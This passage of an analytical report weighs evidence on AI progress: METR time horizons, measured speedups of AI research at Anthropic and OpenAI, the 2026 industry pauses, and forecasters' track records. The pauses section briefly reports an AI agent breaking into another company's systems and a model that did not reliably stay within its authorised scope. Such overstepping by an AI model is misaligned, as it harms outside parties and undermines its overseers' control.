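The larger *k* is, the faster success falls as tasks get longer. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These values imply that *k* is about 0.58. If the curve holds at higher success rates, the model's horizon was about 7 minutes at 90 percent and 2 minutes at 95 percent.

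The AI critic Gary Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the famous graph of 50 percent horizons causes needless panic. He points out that reliability has been the main problem with these systems and that a 50 percent standard doesn't address it. This is a good objection for tasks like paying the gas bill, but a weaker one for research, where a 50 percent success rate can be useful if a quick test shows which attempts worked.

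The 50 percent horizon has grown greatly. The values in this table come from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), except the last, which METR added in May 2026.

| Model | Released | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
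| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The last two values are very uncertain. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. Lee reports that METR's confidence interval for that model's horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. On its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR calls any value above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the graph can't show how much better the newest models are.

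Estimates of the growth rate depend on where the trend starts. METR (2026) revised its tasks in January and calculated three doubling times.

| Trend measured since | Doubling time | Growth in one year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

A correction in March lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent, so the shortest doubling time is probably a little too short. The UK AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of about four months, using METR's 80 percent horizon. Even the slowest of these rates is fast, but people mostly disagree about whether horizons multiply by 4 or by 17 every year.

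### Tidy tests and messy work

METR's tasks are tidier than most research. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin cites METR's own list of differences. A program can score every task, none involves working with other agents, and few penalize mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. Witkin also objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. This second criticism affects the length of the horizons more than their trend. If everyone had finished in half the time, every horizon would be half as long, but the doubling time would be the same.

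AI companies' records of how agents do on real work are self-reported, but they cover the tasks that matter most to the rapid scenario. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated that agents complete 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13 percent.

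Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates from such records that agents reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's tests give values 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR measures task length by the time generally skilled programmers take, and a specialist who knows the code might be up to ten times faster. Even if this difference explained a full factor of ten, the extrapolation for OpenAI would still be about three times too long.

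Naam also argues that the 80 percent horizon at OpenAI is growing much more slowly than forecasts implied. A rough calculation with METR's formula supports him. For OpenAI's two groups of tasks, the table uses lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their ranges.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23 percent | 46 percent |
| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13 percent | 35 percent |
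| Implied 50 percent horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80 percent horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50 percent horizon doubled in about five months, not far from METR's trend, while the 80 percent horizon hardly moved. Readers of the same records can therefore conclude that agents are improving very quickly or barely at all. The lower rows depend on only two data points per month, and the 80 percent horizon lies well outside the range of the data. OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If they hand over harder tasks as the models improve, the success rates understate progress.

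### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Humans still supervise the work Claude "leads". Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. That is a reason for caution, because the automated judge in the freelance tests approved far more work than people did.

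Even if Claude did that 26 percent instantly, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74) if the rest took as long as before. To double the pace, AI would also have to speed up the work that people lead.

That month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. OpenAI claimed only that the system can do some multi-day tasks, and it may still fail most of them. OpenAI's later figures show agents failing nearly two thirds of tasks that take a person four to eight hours.

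Agents are much better at some parts of the job than others. In OpenAI's records, they succeeded 79 percent of the time when monitoring training runs, but only 35 percent when launching them and 25 percent when writing the code that runs finished models. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on the figures, they succeeded 29 percent of the time when building the exercises on which models train, a task OpenBrain's agents do very well in *AI 2027*.

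OpenAI also asked its researchers where the central ideas behind two recent models came from. Staff who worked on initial training credited people with all the ideas for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, but some described developing ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, in conversation with the company's agent Codex. One said his main idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). The researchers who worked on later training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea for both models.

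These are a few people's recollections, and it's hard to say afterwards whose idea something was. But these employees work for a company that would like to have an automated researcher, and they still mostly credit humans. One researcher said he had no confidence that people would keep this advantage for long.

### Tests by outsiders

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents using Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had much the same outcome. Two case studies can't establish a success rate, but they show that an agent can write working code, run the experiments and still produce research that experts in the subject won't accept.

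METR used the NanoGPT speedrun to estimate the cost of making AI training faster. In this public contest, volunteers train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, the volunteers have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. METR interviewed two of the most active volunteers and estimated that each further 1% gain in speed takes about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The volunteers had spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

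Six AI models then worked on an already highly optimised version of the program, with up to $10,000 each for computing and running costs. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR looked for the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only below that budget. The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 made the program about 1.5 percent faster and GPT-5.5 about 1 percent, while the apparent gains of two older models were random noise.

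The project's maintainer thought about 70 percent of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, though many were unoriginal. On this evidence, agents in mid-2026 were good value for small improvements but poor value for larger ones. However, the cost of human work is very uncertain, and newer models have come out since.

### More code and the same number of products

Faster programming doesn't always lead to faster research. The best-known warning against assuming that AI speeds up work is METR's 2025 trial, in which AI tools from early that year slowed experienced developers by 19 percent, according to *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*. The developers believed the tools had made them faster, so the trial is still a good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed. As a measure of AI, the 19 percent figure is now mostly of historical interest,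 because the models have changed so much. METR (2026) has since collected new data on what it describes as AI accelerating developers.

Newer evidence suggests that much of the extra code never reaches users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Developers may be writing code that wasn't worth writing before, or they may be waiting for reviews, tests and decisions that AI hasn't sped up.

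AI companies report even larger increases in code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines and not their quality.

OpenAI tried to avoid the problem by asking 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers, to separate questions, were 40 percent of their team's headcount and 30 percent of its computing power. Someone who would be equally happy with a full team without agents or 60 percent of the team with them must think that agents make each remaining person about 1.7 times as productive (1 / 0.6). By the same reasoning, the second answer implies that having agents is as useful as having about 1.4 times as much computing power (1 / 0.7).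 These are still opinions, since nobody had to give anything up, but the gains they imply are much smaller than an eightfold increase.

### METR's visit to Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best available evidence on the pace of research as a whole. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on unreleased models, computing power and headcount. METR accepts no payment for such work, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

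METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

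METR confidently rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If so, and if the pace has doubled, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast, because 80 percent of the extra progress is 0.8 of the old pace.

The measured acceleration falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do, which would make the comparison misleading. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analyses the benchmarks.

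OpenAI's researchers also use agents constantly, but the company's internal version of the index has risen only about 1.2 times as fast as the index for the best models from all companies. OpenAI's version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI measured 14 points a year for the best models since late 2024.

| Measure | Who measured it | Size of the increase |
|---|---|---|
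| Staff's view of their own productivity at Anthropic | Employees, in informal polls | 12 times |
| Code merged per engineer at Anthropic | Anthropic | 8 times |
| Anthropic's capability index | METR, with Anthropic's data | 1.9 times |
| Index including other developers' models | METR | 1.4 times |
| OpenAI's index against Epoch's trend | OpenAI | 1.2 times |

The less directly a measure tracks an individual's own work, the smaller the increase tends to be. We would expect this if AI mainly speeds up tasks that were only part of what limited research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because faster employees don't make the whole company equally faster. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already complained that the company's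 staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence about the risk.

Naam offers another explanation for Anthropic's acceleration, which is that the company started behind the leaders and catching up is easier than going first. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This doesn't necessarily contradict METR, which ruled out only training compute as an explanation. Other inputs can grow too, such as the number of researchers or the chips used for experiments.

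The biggest weakness of METR's assessment is that readers can't check it. Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary and safer. METR drew its conclusions independently, but nearly all of its data came from the company it was reviewing.

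METR's access produced one useful correction. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version of the same document, Anthropic said it was plausible that the overall speedup had passed that factor, though its central estimate was slightly lower. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was technically consistent with this, but most readers would have imagined a much smaller speedup.

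The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a doubled pace puts reality several months ahead of *AI 2027*, but that depends on which of METR's figures is right. The story's multiplier applies only to algorithms, which account for about half of all progress, so an overall doubling corresponds to a multiplier of 3 (the average of 3 and 1 is 2). The story reaches that multiplier in January 2027, so Anthropic would be about three months ahead. An overall acceleration of 1.4 corresponds to a multiplier of 1.8, which is much closer to the story's 1.5 for early 2026 and would leave reality roughly on schedule or a little behind.

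### Whether the loop feeds itself

In an intelligence explosion, the speedup itself keeps growing, so a doubled pace alone isn't enough to show that one is happening. Suppose better tools raise a company's yearly gain on some index from 10 points to 20. If the gain stays at 20, the tools have provided a single boost. If the resulting models raise it to 30, then 50, and so on, the company is in a self-feeding loop.

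Published estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research have grown, but this doesn't establish that progress is still accelerating. Anthropic's documents for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speedup of at least 1.5 times, those for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, and METR then estimated 1.9. These figures came out within a couple of months and describe nearly the same period. METR says its estimate is higher than the Haiku one because it includes newer, unreleased models. Adding newer models would raise the estimate if progress were still accelerating, but a few unusually good models could also raise it. METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes all three figures.

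OpenAI's records could eventually be more informative. In October, the median researcher used agents that would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices, 62 percent more than in September. The typical researcher's agents now work 5.7 eight-hour shifts per day, about 11 times as many as in May. If more agents led directly to faster progress, OpenAI's models should soon improve faster. The modest rate of 16.4 points a year covers the whole period since August 2025, most of it before the surge in agent use, so it can't yet show whether this is happening. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also notes that apparently finished work often contains mistakes that people have to correct, which uses up some of the time the agents save.

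METR looked for obstacles that might stop the acceleration at Anthropic, such as shortages of data, ideas, or chips for training and experiments. It saw no evidence of a significant one within the next 12 months. That matters because a shortage of chips for experiments is one of the main reasons to doubt an explosion. However, METR has little confidence in its conclusion and changed its mind about the obstacles several times during its visit. Anthropic redacted the details, so outsiders can't compare them with the estimates of *r*, the number that determines whether the loop speeds up.

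Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mostly by assisting them, with some signs that fully autonomous work will matter more soon. According to McCandlish's summary, METR thinks AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. If people have to make those contributions, the number of researchers and their working hours still limit the pace of research, however many agents they supervise.

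There is fairly good evidence that AI speeds up AI research, at least on tasks that a program can grade. The evidence that each speedup leads to further speedups is limited to one year of data from one company, most of it secret.

### The pauses of 2026

The rapid scenario also requires people to let the process run, and in 2026 they interrupted it several times. The incidents with agents on outside computer systems prompted most of these interruptions.

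| When | What the company said or reportedly did |
|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August |
| August | Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks |
| September | OpenAI paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models |
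| September | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October |

OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Associated Press reported the September pause based on OpenAI's announcement. The evidence for the shelving is weaker, because Reuters attributed it to a Wall Street Journal report. According to that report, GPT-6.1 Astra hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

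These cases count against the idea that competition makes stopping impossible. OpenAI held back a finished model while competing fiercely for customers and investors. But most of the evidence comes from companies describing their own restraint, and other work continued after each announcement. For example, the median OpenAI researcher's use of agents rose by 62 percent between September and October, even though the company had just paused tool use by its most capable models. The researchers may have used slightly weaker models.

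The delays were also short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November, weeks after the planned date for the model it had shelved. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September calling for the whole industry to slow down. Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in August or September and another in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Those runs had presumably begun before his essay, so they don't show that he was insincere, but his call for a slowdown did coincide with the fastest progress in the company's history.

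Amodei asked for coordination because a company that slows down alone may fall behind its competitors. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported his call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. Without a rule that binds every company, each has the same incentive as the hundred firms that dropped their approval step.

Most of the pauses followed a visible event, such as an agent breaking into another company's systems. Accelerating research produces no such event, so a company that wants to stop in time has to rely on its measurements. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for this purpose. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

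## Forecasts, their record, and the weight a speculative scenario deserves

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow AI down. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress in the group, had given only even odds that this would happen before 2029. In the spring, the median expert on a large forecasting panel had expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) around 2050.

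### Which event people are forecasting

These dates are more than 20 years apart partly because they are for different events. Lifland and colleagues mean a system so good at AI research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. The panel's broader definition of AGI, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), requires a system to beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks, and to cost no more than five times as much as the person. A system that met the first definition could still fall short of the second if, for example, it couldn't run a hospital rota.

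The panel's midpoint of 2050 assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gave that an 80 percent chance. The chance by 2050 is therefore about 40 percent (0.8 × 0.5). The same calculation with the panel's other dates gives about 20 percent by 2039 and 60 percent by 2065. These figures are approximate because the medians come from separate answers, but they show that the typical expert neither counts on AGI by 2050 nor rules it out for the 2030s.

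| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would choose AI researchers over the best human ones | Likely in 2027 without a deliberate slowdown |
| thezvi, November 2026 | The same | Somewhat under 50 percent in 2027 |
| Experts on the Institute's panel, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80 percent before 2100, with a midpoint of 2050 |
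| Superforecasters on the same panel | The same | 80 percent before 2100, with a midpoint of 2047 |

Superforecasters are people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting competitions. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi complains that people comparing "timelines" often mean different things by the word. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to an automated researcher existed by the end of 2028.

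Definitions can't explain the whole gap, because the AI Futures group expects an intelligence explosion to follow its automated researcher and so would also expect AGI long before 2050. Timing explains a little more, since the panel answered before METR's assessment came out. Part of the disagreement is about what test scores mean. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect AGI late without expecting slow progress on benchmarks. Eli Lifland differs in this way from Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize. Erdil argues that AGI is decades away, and rapidly rising scores wouldn't necessarily change his mind.

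The recent forecasts of an explosion are also less independent than they look, because Lifland and colleagues, thezvi and several others were all responding to METR's heavily redacted report. If METR's estimate proved too high, all of these forecasts would have to change. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), a sceptic says the report "is missing too much", and Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, agrees that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt that any would change their main conclusion.

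### Slow, moderate and rapid progress

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues described three levels of ability that AI might reach by the end of 2030 and asked people how likely each was.

In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day and top up an online grocery order. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of the programming jobs that take a person five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses all freelance programmers, customer service agents, paralegals and clerical workers, and finishes years of research in months or days.

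| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6 percent | 47.4 percent | 14.0 percent |
| Superforecasters | 45.0 percent | 42.4 percent | 12.6 percent |
| General public | 40.8 percent | 41.0 percent | 18.1 percent |

Each figure is the probability that a panel of experts would judge that scenario the best match of the three. The 14 percent therefore includes worlds that only partly resemble the rapid scenario and worlds that go beyond it. Respondents answered between October 2025 and February 2026, before most of the evidence on AI research in the previous section existed. Only about 3 percent of the experts whom Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey, which took eight hours on average, though weighting the economists to resemble everyone invited made little difference to the results.

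The Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered a confusingly similar question in 2025. The average expert predicted that 23 percent of the panel would pick the rapid scenario as the best match in 2030. The Institute at first presented this as a 23 percent chance of the scenario, then corrected its wording after readers objected. The difference matters because an expert could be nearly certain that 23 percent of the panel will pick the rapid scenario, and therefore that most of the panel will not.

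None of these figures is a probability for the gradual scenario, because Karger and colleagues told people to judge what AI could do, regardless of whether anyone would use it. Even their slow scenario describes AI that could easily order Marta's door seal, so a 39 percent chance of slow progress isn't evidence against models handling most correspondence.

The rapid scenario in the survey is closer to the one in *AI 2027*, but most economists don't expect it to have the same consequences. If it came true, the median economist would expect economic growth of 3.5 percent a year in the late 2040s, and 55 percent of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, compared with 62 percent now. In *AI 2027*, leaders and managers do their jobs only as a formality by 2029. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports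 that its panel expects somewhat higher growth, 5 percent in rich countries in 2050, with a one in ten chance of at least 10 percent.

Karger and colleagues find that experts disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they expect different effects from very capable AI, and less because they disagree about whether it will arrive. Their disagreement therefore concerns the last claim the rapid scenario depends on, which is that such systems end up running everyday processes. Better measurements of AI research wouldn't settle that claim.

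The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that people with similar forecasts gave very different reasons for them. Some, for instance, attributed the rush to build data centres to a bubble.

### A forecast of everyday use

The Institute's panel has made one forecast that bears directly on the gradual scenario. In 2025 the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18 percent of American work hours in 2030, up from about 4.1 percent in November 2024. The public expected 10 percent.

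The share has to grow by about 28 percent a year to reach 18 percent by the end of 2030. It grew by about 33 percent a year up to May 2026, when it was 6.3 percent. But it grew by only about 16 percent a year if measured up to the odd August survey, which gave 5.3 percent. One more survey could therefore make the experts look either well calibrated or much too optimistic.

Even 18 percent would be far from models handling most work. But models could still be writing most office email at that level, since a useful model takes little time per message.

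The panel also expected the average American chatbot user to want about $450 to give up AI for a month in 2026, or $5,400 a year. In experiments from 2019, people wanted about $8,400 to give up email for a year. The methods differ, so the comparison is loose, and a few heavy users who would want enormous sums raise the average for AI. But it suggests that many people still find chatbots easier to give up than email.

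### Ninety percent by 2026

Hellström repeated an estimate that computers would create at least 90 percent of all internet content by 2026. He attributes it to a 2022 report by the European police agency Europol. The estimate was far too high for text on the web, since about 24 percent of pages contained AI text in August 2026, as an earlier section described.

The estimate is hard to score strictly because it doesn't define "content" or name a unit. Computers were producing weather pages and bus timetables long before language models, and counting videos by the minute would give a different answer from counting pages. But simple arithmetic should have raised doubts about the estimate. If nobody deletes the existing human pages, machines have to add nine pages for each of them to reach 90 percent. Even if models had written every page published since ChatGPT came out, they would have written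 less than about 30 percent of the pages in Pew's sample.

Many people repeated the 90 percent figure, but repeating it added no evidence. Anyone predicting how far the technology will spread needs to explain who will do the writing and what will happen to everything people have already written.

### *AI 2027* and its own timetable

*AI 2027* is easier to check because it gives dates and quantities, and its stated goal is predictive accuracy. Its authors at first judged that events were running behind the story's pace, but they reversed that verdict in November 2026. Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's estimates for Anthropic that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would put events five months ahead of the story.

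The lead depends on how one converts that factor into the story's multiplier for algorithms. Simple averaging, as in the previous section, converts 1.7 to about 2.4, which would put Anthropic roughly on schedule in October 2026.

These measurements cover only the part of the scenario in which AI speeds up research. We can't use them to check whether the speedup will keep growing, whether a company's AI will deceive its staff, or how a committee will vote, so the scenario's ending could be wrong even if all its early dates prove correct.

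The group's changes of mind are another reason for caution. Between August and November, Kokotajlo brought his even-odds date forward by more than a year because of one report. This may have been the right response to surprising evidence, although thezvi thinks most of that evidence was available months earlier. A forecast that moved this far in three months could move back if the next report is disappointing.

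### Forecasts that were too slow

Forecasts of what AI can do have more often been too low. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts to predict risks to humanity and many short-term developments. On average, experts gave AI an 8.6 percent chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and superforecasters gave it 2.3 percent. AI did reach that standard by then. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) also reports that experts gave probabilities of 21.4, 25 and 43.5 percent to AI doing as well as it did on three other benchmarks.

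One event that the experts gave an 8.6 percent chance proves little, because such events should happen about one time in 12. If the four results were independent, the experts' forecasts would imply only a 0.2 percent chance of all four happening (0.086 × 0.214 × 0.25 × 0.435). But all four misses probably came from a single mistake, which was underestimating how fast language models would improve. The misses are good evidence of that mistake, but they don't do much to show that the same people are bad at forecasting in general.

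Neither superforecasters nor specialists have earned automatic trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 short-term questions.

*Slopworld 2035* also misjudged where AI was heading. In 2025 it pointed out that language models did badly on the American mathematical olympiad, and took this as a sign that they were learning to pass tests without learning to reason. It also noted that forecasting bots had yet to beat the best humans in structured competitions. Both observations were fair at the time. But AI reached the olympiad gold-medal standard in July 2025, and in early September 2026 two AI models took the top places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict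 the future*.

Few people expected AI to match top human forecasters so soon. In a debate that the Forecasting Research Institute described in October 2025, the statistician Nate Silver expected it to take 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen correctly expected it to take one or two.

The panel's newer forecasts of METR's 80 percent time horizon already looked too low before the survey closed. In April 2026 the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR added a model with a horizon of 3.1 hours.

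Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of such predictions, including his own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. Experts were closer, and only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. Todd suggests that what these leaders predicted would take six months usually took six to 18 months.

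Some forecasts were worse. In December 2024 Elon Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. In mid-2026 the best agent still completed only one in five office tasks on *OSWorld 2.0*.

Todd's review covers a period of unusually fast progress and deals mainly with what AI can do. A review of predictions about self-driving cars from the late 2010s would have favoured the sceptics. There are far fewer scored predictions of how widely people will use AI, and the most famous, the 90 percent figure, was much too high. So the record gives some reason to expect surprises in ability, but no comparable reason to expect them in everyday use.

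### Asking AI for the forecast

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* explains why asking AI how likely each scenario is wouldn't settle much. AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, such as who will win an election, but they have been worse at conditional questions, such as what would happen to the stock market if a particular party won. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year earlier, the systems seemed not to fully understand conditional questions. Experts expect gradual improvement but think AI is still behind top superforecasters on them.

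A scenario consists almost entirely of conditional questions. To judge the rapid one, a forecaster has to estimate how likely research is to speed up if AI can do most of it, then how likely that speedup is to cause further speedups, and so on. No one can yet check a 20-year forecast by an AI system that has existed for one year, or one by human superforecasters, who earned their reputations mostly on questions that resolved much sooner.

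### Why details persuade

In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked a second group to estimate the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second group's estimate was more than three times as high. The two estimates can't both be right, because a suspension that follows an invasion can't be more likely than a suspension for any reason. Tversky and Kahneman published the result in 1983 as one of many examples of what they called the conjunction fallacy.

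The invasion gives people a reason for the break in relations, and a reason makes an event easier to imagine. Scenarios about AI work the same way. People may find it easier to believe that AI will take power after reading about a leaked memo and a 6–4 vote, even though each detail makes the story less probable.

The arithmetic from the start of this report, in which five steps at 80 percent each give only 33 percent, is the usual remedy. It is easy to misuse, because the steps may share a cause. Suppose each of five steps has a 60 percent chance. If they are independent, all five happen about 8 percent of the time. Now suppose there are two equally likely kinds of world. In one, AI research turns out to be easy to automate and each step has a 95 percent chance. In the other it turns out to be hard, and each has a 25 percent chance. Each step taken alone still has a 60 percent chance, but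 all five now happen about 39 percent of the time:

0.5 × 0.95⁵ + 0.5 × 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.39

The rapid scenario's claims are probably linked in this way. If AI can choose good research questions, it is more likely both to speed up research as a whole and to learn unfamiliar work. The gradual scenario's claims seem less closely linked. If models are cheap and capable, people are more likely to use them for writing as well as reading, but it isn't much harder for a council to go back to paper if the public demands it.

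Separate routes to the same outcome also raise its probability. Three independent routes with a 33 percent chance each would give a 70 percent chance that at least one succeeds. If all three depend on the same breakthrough, the total could be as low as 33 percent. Someone who rejects one detailed story therefore still has to consider other ways its outcome could happen. For example, models could come to handle both sides of councils' correspondence because residents prefer it, because budgets shrink, or because the standard office software includes them.

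### Scenarios that need less from AI

*Slopworld 2035* ranks its disaster above a takeover by superintelligence mainly because it requires much less capable AI. The disaster also doesn't depend on the AI's intentions, since a well-meaning system can still do a terrible job.

The argument is sound as far as it goes. Any AI able to outwit humanity could presumably also write a plausible building plan, so the lower level of ability can't be less likely than the higher one. But ability is only part of what a scenario requires:

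chance of scenario = chance that AI is capable enough × chance that everything else then happens

A disaster that requires less capable AI usually requires bigger mistakes by people, so it can be less likely overall. In an example with invented figures, there might be a 95 percent chance that AI becomes capable enough for a disaster through mediocre AI, and a 2 percent chance that people then trust it with nuclear weapons, which gives the disaster a probability of 1.9 percent. For a takeover, there might be a 20 percent chance that AI becomes capable enough and a 30 percent chance that the rest follows, which gives 6 percent.

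The argument works better for ordinary mediation, which doesn't depend on anyone making a terrible mistake. Models can already write a note to a plumber, so the first factor is close to 1. Most of the doubt is about whether people will choose to use them, stop checking what they write, and find it hard to go back.

The rapid scenario could also overtake the gradual one before it is complete. Suppose there is a 25 percent chance that the rapid scenario leads to models handling most correspondence before 2045, and a 60 percent chance that they get there gradually by 2045 if it doesn't. The gradual scenario then has a 45 percent chance (0.75 × 0.6), and the chance of reaching that point by either route is 70 percent. Better evidence for an intelligence explosion would lower the gradual scenario's probability but raise the total.

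### Past technologies and present models

Economists who expect only modest changes often point to history. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, they mention past growth rates, slow adoption, ageing populations and policy responses. History is a sensible starting point, but the forecast depends on which part of it one chooses.

A formula that the mathematician Laplace developed gives a crude estimate for something that has never happened. After *n* trials without a success, the chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials is:

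*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

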